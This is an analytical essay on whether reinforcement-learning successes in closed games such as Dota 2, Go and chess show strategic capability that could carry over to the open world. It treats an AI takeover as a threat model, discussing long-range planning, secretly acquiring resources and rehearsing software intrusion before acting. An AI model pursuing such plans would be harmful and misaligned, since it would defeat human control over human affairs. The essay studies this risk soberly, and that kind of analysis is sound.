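# What Reinforcement Learning Results in Closed Games Show About Strategic Capability in the Open World

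## The inference from game results to real-world strategy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the outcome, and a training algorithm changes the program so that actions followed by higher scores become more likely. Between 2016 and 2019, programs trained this way beat one of the best human Go players, the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and the strongest existing chess programs. Some played in ways that looked strategic, giving up an immediate advantage for a larger one much later.

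Some people argue that if trial and error in a game can produce long-range strategy, perhaps similar training could one day produce a system able to plan and carry out a takeover in the real world. The usual reply is that games are bounded and fully specified, unlike the real world.

Chess, Go and Dota 2 are closed games, meaning that their designers fix the rules, legal actions, end point and scoring in advance. Elections and wars take place in the open world, where nobody has a complete list of the states, actions or rules, and where other people can change the conditions. An agent, in this field, is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its strategic reach is how far ahead in time, and over how wide a range of means and other actors, it can plan and act effectively. The dispute is about how much success in a closed game reveals about strategic reach in the open world.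 A takeover scenario, a hypothetical case in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's wishes, would require a great deal of strategic reach.

### How OpenAI Five learned to play

The running example here is OpenAI Five, an agent that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, a "hero", and gathers gold to make it stronger. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, and the match ends when one team destroys the main structure in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that a match lasts about 45 minutes and that OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 actions per match. A game of chess usually takes 80 moves and a game of Go 150.

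An episode is one complete run of a task, from a reset starting position to an end, which here means one match. The policy is the trained rule that turns the agent's observations into an action. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It took in the history of observations and output a probability for each possible action. Five copies of it played the five heroes.

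The parameters started out random, and OpenAI (2018) reported that in the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. Within hours of training they were gathering gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and within days they were following the basic strategies of human players, although the system had not been trained on recordings of human matches. The reward, the number that training increases, drove this change. The aim was to win, but a win or a loss comes only once in 20,000 steps. The team therefore used reward shaping, adding rewards for intermediate events such as kills and collecting gold to the reward for the final result.

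The training algorithm also needs to know how much the future counts. The discount factor, written γ, is the number just below 1 by which it multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. From this follows the reward horizon, the stretch of time over which future rewards still carry substantial weight:

reward horizon = step length / (1 − γ)

OpenAI Five's steps were 0.133 seconds long. For most of its training, the discount factor γ set a horizon of minutes rather than the length of a match. At γ = 0.9993, for example, the horizon is about three minutes.

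Opponents came from self-play, in which an agent trains against present or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones, to keep it from settling into a style that worked only against its current self. Self-play also means that the opponent is always about equally good, so even a small improvement shows up in the results, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains.

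The agent trained for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, and played about 45,000 years of Dota by OpenAI's count. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although Berner and colleagues included in its wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The agent played a reduced version of Dota, in which it could handle 17 of the game's 117 heroes and hand-written scripts decided the order in which they bought items.

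Two systems from Google's laboratory DeepMind usually come up in the same discussions. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned each by playing against itself, and beat the best earlier programs. Unlike OpenAI Five, it also searched through possible continuations before each move. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveling the Playing Field* that it beat two professionals in private matches, then lost a live match to one of them after DeepMind changed the agent so that it no longer saw the whole map at once.

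### From a match to a takeover

Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents rewarded over short periods have shown long-range strategy in games.
2. The ability comes from the training method and not from the game.
3. Therefore such training could yield strategy on the scale of a takeover.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up the side of the map safest for its own heroes in exchange for control of the side safest for the enemy's. Professional players had taken up this tactic only in the preceding few years, and the commentator Blitz, who played against the system, said he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. OpenAI's researchers had expected games this long to require new techniques such as hierarchical RL, in which one part of an agent sets subgoals and another pursues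 them, but the existing algorithm was enough at sufficient scale. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) observes that neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar had ready-made larger units of action to plan with, yet both reached a very high level in games that take thousands of actions.

It is less clear what kind of ability this was. *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, a blog post from the summer of 2018, distinguishes plans from planning. According to the post, the network can follow a long plan, but the planning happened during training, much as evolution gives animals competent behaviour that they do not understand. The post also suggests that Dota may need less strategy than people had supposed, because a player with superb execution and a few dozen well-learned patterns could win without an elaborate model of the opponent. Stored plans still win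 matches, so the first premise still stands. But good responses to Dota situations help little in different situations, which makes the second premise harder to defend.

The inference depends mostly on that premise, which is difficult to test because RL always needs an environment to learn from. Every result comes from both a method and a game, so crediting the method alone assumes that some other environment could have served as well as the game. Success in several games helps only a little. Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 differ in many ways, but all of them have written rules, an exact result and a program that can run the game as often as the trainers like, and critics think these shared features are responsible for the success.

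The conclusion also extends the game results to a larger scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the relevant ability "strategizing", which means making long-term plans for distant goals. A plan for a takeover would run for years, and five years are as long as 58,000 Dota matches played back to back. It might require setting up companies to raise money, running political campaigns in several countries, and keeping laboratories hidden. There would be many other actors, not divided neatly into two teams. The planner would have to acquire most of its resources along the way, since no rule provides them at the start. OpenAI Five could lose the same kind of battle thousands of times while it learned to win, but the planner could not count on a second try, because a failed takeover would alert everyone who could prevent the next one.

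People who argue from games to the wider world mostly stop short of conclusions about real-world strategy. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its results showed RL could yield long-term planning, and hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, passed the human level at Go after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program as some evidence for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might overtake people. He was inferring from one game to AI in general, but not to any particular strategic ability. Journalists have gone further. Canaan and colleagues describe an article that presented the same program as a case of AI becoming "smart and self-aware" and raised concerns about what it might do if the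 military used it.

Several researchers told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that games were a poor guide. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, was more hopeful and thought self-play might also train systems to hold conversations.

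Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, was harsher in 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the field's years of RL on games had been "a bit of a misstep", and that he had never seen how games would lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human thought. His own project at the time was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He said it failed because a network with no prior training almost never stumbles on a reward in that setting. Today's computer-using agents start from a large language model, which has already learned a great deal from human text. Karpathy's criticism is therefore about games as a route to general AI. It doesn't settle what RL can do when it starts from a language model, and neither do the Dota 2 results.

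### Four claims

Some of these people contradict one another less than they seem to, because they are making claims of different kinds. It helps to keep four of them apart:

- An existence claim is that some agent trained in a given way can show a given ability at all.
- A method claim is that a training procedure would also work in another kind of environment.
- An agent claim is that the trained agent itself would perform well in another environment.
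- A limit claim is that agents of a given kind cannot do something, or would gain little from trying.

The match against OG showed that a large enough run of self-play can produce an agent that beats the best human team at a game of 20,000 steps. One such example is enough to prove an existence claim. The result also refutes a limit claim that OpenAI's own researchers had believed, that games of this length were beyond RL without hierarchical methods.

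The agent claim is at the opposite extreme. OpenAI Five can only output Dota actions, so it cannot send an email or run a company. When the game's publisher changed the rules, OpenAI had to carry over the old parameters and continue training. The agent was somewhat flexible within the game. It had trained only alongside copies of itself, but to OpenAI's surprise, it could play on a team with humans without further training. AlphaZero seems to have been less flexible. Canaan and colleagues summarise a criticism by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who noted that AlphaZero could not handle variations of its games without retraining. The original inference can still worry someone who doesn't believe a Dota agent could seize power, because the worry is about what the same kind of training might produce elsewhere, and that is a method claim.

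Berner and colleagues give a good example of how to state such an inference. They hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous environment that is zero-sum, has two teams, and can be simulated in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. The claim is bold but limited by its conditions, each of which corresponds to something the training used. "Zero-sum" means that one side's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI enforced this by subtracting the opposing team's reward, which kept the two sides from finding ways for both to profit. Parallel simulation fit 45,000 years of play into ten months, and OpenAI conceded that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

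A takeover scenario does not fit these conditions. It has many sides, some of which would gain from cooperation, and no one has a simulator of human society as trustworthy as a copy of Dota 2 was for OpenAI. But these are conditions under which the researchers expect RL to succeed, and their hypothesis does not cover environments that fall outside them. The lack of a simulator therefore does not show that RL would fail in the open world.

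To show that, the critic needs a limit claim with its own evidence. One such claim about the open world, which may or may not be right, is that it is too unpredictable for any planner, however able, to benefit from planning far ahead. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* makes a narrower claim and predicts that even if OpenAI Five beat professionals, members of the public would find some strange way to defeat it. The 42 losses partly support this prediction, and one human team won ten games in a row. But the losses are few compared with more than 7,000 victories, and an agent with an exploitable weakness in Dota could still be formidable. The losses are evidence of a limit on how robust this agent was, which is a weaker claim than a limit on what the method can produce.

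### What would justify the step

Scientists in other fields often have to reason from a setting they can study to one they cannot. Toxicologists, for example, give a compound to rats to learn what it would do to people. This inference is reasonable to the extent that rats and people share the relevant mechanism. If the rat's liver breaks the compound down by the same route as the human liver, harm in the rat suggests that the compound may also harm people. Resemblance alone settles little, and so does a long list of differences, because many differences between rats and people have no bearing on a given poison.

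The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls one problem with extrapolation the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for how a compound acts in people, a toxicologist must already know a good deal about how it acts in people, and with enough of that knowledge the rats become unnecessary. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, which discusses Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on large language models are also problems of extrapolation.

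People who extrapolate from game results to real-world strategy and people who dismiss those results both assume an account of open-world strategy that nobody has established. Berner and colleagues write that complex video games begin to capture the complexity and continuous nature of the real world. They are right, but this supports extrapolation only if real-world strategy depends mainly on handling complexity and continuity. A sceptic who answers that it depends entirely on trust, say, or on changing the rules, is making the same kind of assumption. If either side had an established account of open-world strategy, it would have little need for the Dota results.

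Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms stage by stage, concentrating on the stages where the two settings are likely to differ. This requires some knowledge of the target setting, but less than the full answer. For RL in games the mechanism is reasonably well known: the agent generates an enormous amount of experience, a score separates good play from bad, the algorithm assigns credit to the actions that led to the score, and opponents expose remaining weaknesses. We can then check whether the open world offers an equivalent of each stage. Better still, an experimenter can remove one ingredient from a game, such as frequent rewards or constant rules, and measure how much ability is lost. OpenAI did a small experiment of this sort on a simpler one-against-one version of Dota and found that frequent rewards helped greatly but were not indispensable. With rewards only for winning and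 losing, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well below the best agent.

What a high level of skill shows about a system depends partly on how much experience the system had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. A designer can get almost any level of skill from a system that barely generalises by giving it unlimited experience or enough built-in knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, applies this point to chess and Go, where performance measures one particular skill that training data and prior knowledge can inflate.

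OpenAI Five is an extreme case of an agent that became skilled while learning very little from each game. Blitz needed eight years, and a hint from professionals, to learn the tactic of trading one side of the map for the other. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* estimates that the agent had played about three thousand years of Dota by the time it displayed this tactic in June 2018. If an open-world task allows only a handful of attempts, how much an agent learns from each one matters more than the skill it could eventually reach.

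This is a serious objection to reading OpenAI Five's victory as a sign of general strategic ability, but a weaker one to the method claim. A plan that works is dangerous however inefficient the process that found it, and inefficiency does not prevent a system from finding such a plan if somebody can easily supply the experience it needs. Some critics also dispute how Chollet measures skill acquisition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports the criticism that his ARC-AGI tests, sets of abstract puzzles that people find easy, may measure aptitude at that class of puzzle more than intelligence. However, the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one does not depend on those tests.

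### How far a win should move belief

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let H be the hypothesis that RL of this kind can produce strategic capability on the scale of a takeover, and let E be its success in games. The strength of E as evidence for H is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. The posterior odds on H are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

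Suppose someone gives H a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). She thinks enough computing power would produce success in closed games whether or not it would in the open world, so she puts the probability of E at 0.95 if H is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264 and her probability from 20 per cent to just under 21, so for her the defeat of a world champion is very weak evidence for H.

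Her colleague also starts at 20 per cent, but he believes that whatever would stop RL in the open world would probably have stopped it in Dota 2 as well. He therefore puts the probability of E at 0.30 if H is false, which makes the ratio about 3.2 and raises his probability of H to 44 per cent. The two agree about what happened in the match and differ only over how likely the success was if open-world reach is unattainable, so their disagreement is about the second premise.

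The fact that OpenAI's researchers were surprised does not by itself favor either hypothesis. An unexpected event is still weak evidence if it was about equally unlikely under both hypotheses. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.095, for example, the ratio is again close to 1. The surprise matters only if the obstacle the researchers wrongly expected was also a reason to doubt H.

Suppose that a hypothesis about real-world strategy, H, requires two things. The first, A, is that existing algorithms can learn strategies thousands of steps long. The second, B, is everything else H needs, such as learning without a simulator or a clear score. If A has a probability of 50 per cent, and B has a probability of 20 per cent given A, then H has a probability of 10 per cent. If the Dota result then establishes A beyond doubt, the probability of H doubles to 20 per cent, an increase that a flat dismissal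 of game results would miss. Further wins at closed games would neither raise nor lower that figure, because A is already certain and the wins carry no information about B.

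## Fixed rules that the agent can practise on

Chess has the same rules in an agent's millionth game as in its first. Researchers call an environment stationary when its rules and probabilities stay the same over time. Because the rules of chess are public, a programmer can write a simulator, a program that takes any position and move and returns the exact position that follows.

A simulator also lets the agent return to an earlier position and try a different move after seeing where the first one led, which a general or a company director cannot do. Each game requires only computing time, so the agent can practise for as long as its trainers will pay for the computers.

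The amount of practice matters because good and bad choices often differ only slightly. If one move in some position wins 52 per cent of games and another wins 50 per cent, an agent that judges only by results needs about 5,000 games with each move to tell them apart with fair confidence. With n games per move, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), which falls to one percentage point, half the gap, at n = 5,000. A simulator can set up the same position 10,000 times. In the open world the position may never come up again, and if a rule changes halfway through the trials, half of the results come from play under the old rule.

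### Searching with known rules

AlphaZero uses a simulator to choose its moves as well as to practise, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Before moving, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. Each line starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that value to its running averages for the moves that led there. During training, the program explored 800 lines per move.

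The search ends with a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because they take account of what happens later. The program plays on in this way to the end of the game, where the rules supply the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

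plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves its first guess towards what the search found. A better network makes the next search better, and the next search then gives the network a better target.

Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero has "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, recognise the end of a game and score it. In chess, it played 44 million training games in nine hours. If those games lasted about 80 moves each, the program searched about 2.8 trillion lines of play, returning to the current position after each one. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing any.

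OpenAI Five learned long-range tactics by playing each match from start to finish, without taking back moves. An agent can therefore do without search if it can play the whole game enough times.

### Learning the rules from play

After AlphaZero, it was reasonable to suspect that planning of this kind worked only where somebody could write the rules down. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested this with a program called MuZero. It searches much as AlphaZero does, but with a model that it has learned in place of the rules. The model has three parts:

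- A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds in the actions it chose, and runs the model forward for five steps. It then compares the predicted rewards with the rewards that followed, the predicted values with later results, and the predicted move probabilities with those its searches produced. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps predict these three quantities, so it need not resemble a chessboard.

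MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The same algorithm set a record on 57 Atari 2600 video games, where methods that plan with a model had done badly. These results show that planning at a superhuman level does not require somebody to supply the rules.

MuZero still needs the game itself for training. On Atari it used 20 billion frames of experience per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version, which re-analysed old games with its newest network, used a hundredth as much experience, but its median score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, against 2,041 per cent for the full version. Both versions relied on the real game to correct the model's mistakes, to provide the score, and to list the legal moves at the start of each search. The rules also stayed the same throughout. Schrittwieser and colleagues hope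 their method will make it possible to tackle real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. They showed that the planner can search without a simulator, but all of its experience still came from a perfect copy of the game.

The written rules of chess are correct for any move, but a learned model may also be wrong about play unlike what it has seen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested MuZero's model on policies unlike those that had produced its training data and found that it became increasingly inaccurate. When the search ran without the network's move suggestions, planning with the learned model fell further behind planning with the true rules in most of the games tested. This matters in the open world because a learned model has the least data about plans that nobody has tried. These results concern only the models that MuZero learns, and a model trained on a wider range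 of behaviour might do better.

### When Dota 2 changed

OpenAI Five had to deal with changing rules because Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, kept releasing new versions, and a fair match against professionals had to use the latest one. OpenAI's engineers also kept changing what the agent could see and do. Berner and colleagues carried the agent over from one version to the next using a method they call "surgery", which they performed more than twenty times in ten months.

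The easiest surgeries added a new observation, such as the time until a certain monster would appear. The engineers added connections for the new input and set them all to zero, so the edited network behaved exactly like the old one. Further training then moved the connections away from zero if the new information was useful.

No edit of this kind can preserve an agent's skill when the game itself changes. Three of the surgeries coincided with new versions of Dota 2, which added items and abilities and, in one case, changed the map. The engineers found it fairly safe to switch the training games to the new version, because the old policy "played well enough" there to adapt. The last of these updates came eight days before the match against OG.

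Where they could, the engineers introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. They had learned to do this from a failure with "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero at once. A hand-written script had controlled buyback, and when the engineers gave the network control all at once, it used the action badly. Because both sides in self-play now misused buyback, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to that misuse, and its overall skill dropped sharply.

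After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the network design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing to adjust its network, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. (A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

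The ratio of 770 to 150 is better evidence of how much extra compute it takes to build an agent while its design is still changing than of how much rule changes add. Rule changes were only one difference between the original run and Rerun. Most of the original run's surgeries altered the observations or the network and left the rules of Dota alone, and the team also used the run to experiment with training settings. Berner and colleagues report that the agent with all the surgeries levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch, so something in its long history held it back.

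Surgery was faster than starting again after each major change, which the team roughly estimated would have taken 40 months instead of ten. An agent trained by self-play can therefore adapt to moderate changes in a game without losing most of what it has learned. But the agent here adapted during training, over a great many games in each new version. Someone also had to notice the change, edit the network and supply a simulator of the new rules, and a person or company affected by a new law has no such simulator.

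### Small changes in older experiments

Many Atari games came with alternative modes, which their designers added decades ago to entertain people. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these modes to study DQN, an early deep RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the screen. They trained it on the default mode for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes with no further learning.

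The transferred agent did badly. In a mode of Space Invaders where the player's shields slide from side to side, it averaged 259 points, while an agent trained on that mode from the start averaged 754. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the rule "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode. But in a mode with heavier traffic and cars that vary their speed, the transferred agent scored 15.8, about half the 29.9 of an agent trained on that mode. DQN had evidently learned something more specific than the rule.

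Training an agent on only one version of a game does not reward it for learning things that carry over to other versions. A memorised response to a particular pattern of cars earns as much as a general one. The failure is therefore due partly to the training and partly to the algorithm. Farebrother and colleagues also found that regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorising, gave DQN features it could reuse, so it learned the new modes from less experience.

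Procgen, a set of 16 games, gives agents the variety that Atari lacks. A program generates each level from a random number, with a new layout, graphics and starting positions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that this diversity makes Procgen well suited to measuring generalisation. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels, or 500 in the harder setting, and then plays levels drawn from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games for leading algorithms, including PPO, which trained OpenAI Five.

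The rules of a Procgen game stay the same from level to level, so these agents did worse just because the scenery was new. But they were small networks trained only on the game they were playing. Many of today's agents start from a large language model, and a forecast of their abilities based on the Atari or Procgen results would have been much too low.

### Games that come without instructions

Newer tests withhold the rules. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, released an interactive set of turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent is "never told the objective nor provided instructions". It has to try actions, work out what they do, and decide for itself what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report from two months earlier, describes a scoring rule that would compare how efficiently people and machines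 use their actions, so the score would depend on more than the share of games completed.

People can solve all of these games. At the release, the best score the foundation reported for a leading model was 0.50 per cent. By late July it had measured 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

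The two figures differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened. The lower figure came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, so it is the one to compare with other models. The higher figure came from a harness with record-keeping features designed by OpenAI. It counts just as much for an existence claim, because it shows that some available combination of model and software can work out nearly all of these games. It also suggests that much of what the model lacked under standard conditions was a good way of keeping track of its own experience.

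*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test that uses 20 new text games, whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The player knows the goal and sees a list of available actions, but has to discover the rules by playing. An agent gets ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. Its network does not change between attempts, so it can learn only from its notes or its record of earlier play. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

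| Player | Average of peak scores | Average over all attempts | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| Five best human records in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |

OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison of eleven models in OpenCode, and Opus 5.5 led with a peak of 80.1. The older Opus 5 did slightly better in Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model.

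The human lead in peak scores is smaller than it looks. The "best human record" uses the highest-scoring person in each game separately, and some of those top scores, each the best of 25 or so people, will be partly luck. An agent's peak is an average over three trials. When the human score is instead the average of the five best people in each game, both agents in the table come out ahead. When scores are averaged over all attempts, the agents beat even the best human records by a wide margin.

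These agents had at most ten attempts, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. The objection that game-playing agents learn very little from each game is therefore much weaker here than it was for OpenAI Five. However, a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text before its first attempt. Although the games are new, that text includes a good deal about how to investigate an unfamiliar situation, so these successes give little support to the claim that self-play alone would produce the same ability.

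### Hidden rules and changing rules

A hidden rule that stays fixed is much easier to deal with than one that changes. Everything an agent learns about a fixed rule remains true, so the agent can rule out explanations one by one, and once it has the right one, it can stop testing and use it. In ten of the Learn2Play games, the same situation also repeats exactly and outcomes involve no chance, so an unexpected result can only mean that the player has misunderstood something. If the rules could change, the same result might mean that a belief that used to be correct is now false. The agent would have to decide which beliefs to give up, and would have to keep testing methods that still seemed to work.

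Suppose a rule has a 5 per cent chance of changing before each new attempt. What the agent learned about the rule n attempts ago then still holds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half when n reaches 14. On average, only about the last 20 attempts took place under the present rule. An agent that had played millions of games would have hardly more relevant experience than a beginner who had played 20, unless it had also learned something general about how the rules tend to change.

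The other ten Learn2Play games come closest to testing this. Their characters, objects or layouts change between attempts, but the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these versions with controls in which nothing changed. Seven of the nine combinations of model and harness improved more slowly in the changing versions. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per attempt in the controls and 2.23 in the changing versions. Opus 5 in OpenCode had a smaller drop, from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 used what it had learned from earlier bosses on new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents remembered the menu position of a successful choice and picked the same position after the menu had changed.

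Other habits that Li and colleagues observed would probably do more harm if the rules changed. In a game about forging gems, one agent condensed its experience into written advice after each attempt. When one combination of ingredients failed, it added a warning against many others, including one that would have succeeded. Agents that kept a full record of their earlier play could recheck the evidence and revise such conclusions. The agents also repeated themselves more than people did. In the fixed games, the similarity between actions in consecutive attempts was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the three best human players. Repetition makes sense while the rules stay the same, and it is partly why the agents' averages were so high.

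Language-model agents might still be able to cope with changing rules. An experimenter could test this by changing a Learn2Play rule halfway through a trial, without warning, and counting how many attempts an agent needed to recover. If the strongest agents recovered within two or three attempts, games' fixed rules would be a much weaker reason to discount agents' performance in them.

Some parts of the open world are fixed too. The laws of physics are as fixed as the rules of chess, and an agent that wants to practise breaking into a particular piece of software can often install a copy and reset it as many times as it likes. It can't do this with a government, which may also change its rules because of what the agent has just done. A takeover plan would probably include some steps the agent can rehearse and some it can't, and AlphaZero's success is better evidence about the steps it can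 rehearse.

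## Frequent and reliable feedback

An agent improves with practice only if it gets some indication of how well it did. Three properties of this feedback need to be separated: how often a reward arrives, how closely it tracks the real goal, and how many attempts the agent gets. People who doubt that game results carry over often combine all three when they say that games give "dense feedback" and life does not. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of RL environments, treats the frequency of rewards as independent of their source. The number of attempts also varies separately.

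| Task | How often a reward arrives | How closely it tracks the goal | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Once per game, after about 150 moves | Exactly | Millions of games |
| Dota 2 with shaped rewards | Many times a minute | Roughly, except for the final result | About two million matches a day |
| A takeover scenario | No score, only scattered signs of progress | Nobody knows | Probably one |

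The number of Dota 2 matches is calculated from the 180 years of play a day that OpenAI reported in 2018, at 45 minutes a match.

AlphaZero mastered Go with one reward per game, so infrequent rewards alone do not put a task beyond RL. But AlphaZero learned from millions of games, while an AI planning a takeover might not get a second try.

### The rewards OpenAI Five received

At the start of the project, OpenAI's team drew on its members' knowledge of Dota 2 to list events that players generally consider good or bad, and gave each one a number. The team made only minor changes afterwards. The list that Berner and colleagues published includes these entries:

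| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 to every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 to every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 to the hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 to the hero |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 to the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 to the hero |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward.

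The program subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward to keep the game zero-sum, so gold that both teams gather at the same rate earns neither team any reward. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the match. The table lists a larger reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, but destroying one after 30 minutes earns only about 1.3.

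A final adjustment divided rewards among teammates:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

The parameter τ, called "team spirit", sets how much the five heroes share their rewards. A low value early in training made it clearer which hero's actions had led to a reward. At τ = 1, the heroes share all rewards equally, which fits the aim of winning as a team.

With reward shaping, an agent may get more reward by collecting the intermediate rewards than by pursuing the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every situation s, with zero for the end of the episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever it moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, the discounted additions sum to a constant that depends only on the starting situation, so they cannot change which policy is best. OpenAI Five's reward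 for health came close to this form, since a hero that lost health and recovered it ended up with roughly the same total reward as before. Its reward for gold did not, because the hero kept the reward after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues based their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply.

The rewards worked anyway, apparently even with a serious error in them. The forum post *jsevillamol's Shortform* relays an account of a bug that heavily penalised OpenAI Five's heroes for reaching level 25. The agent still beat good players. The story is second-hand and concerns a single bug, but it suggests that a shaped reward can be quite wrong in places and still produce skilful play.

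OpenAI also removed the intermediate rewards from the full five-a-side game, as it had in the one-against-one experiment described earlier. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the agent that beat OG 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one with intermediate rewards and played the opening less well, though it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, close to its only reward. This was one small run, and the team also lengthened the reward horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the intermediate rewards. It does show that an agent can learn to play Dota competently from a single reward at the end of thousands of steps.

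### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

Suppose that a task takes H steps, that a random action has probability p of being a fatal error, and that the only reward comes at the end. The probability that a random run survives is

(1 − p)^H

If the chance of failure at each step, p, is 1 per cent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 100-step task and about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-step task. It would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to complete the longer task once. Until then, every attempt gets the same score, so the scores provide no basis for reinforcing one action over another.

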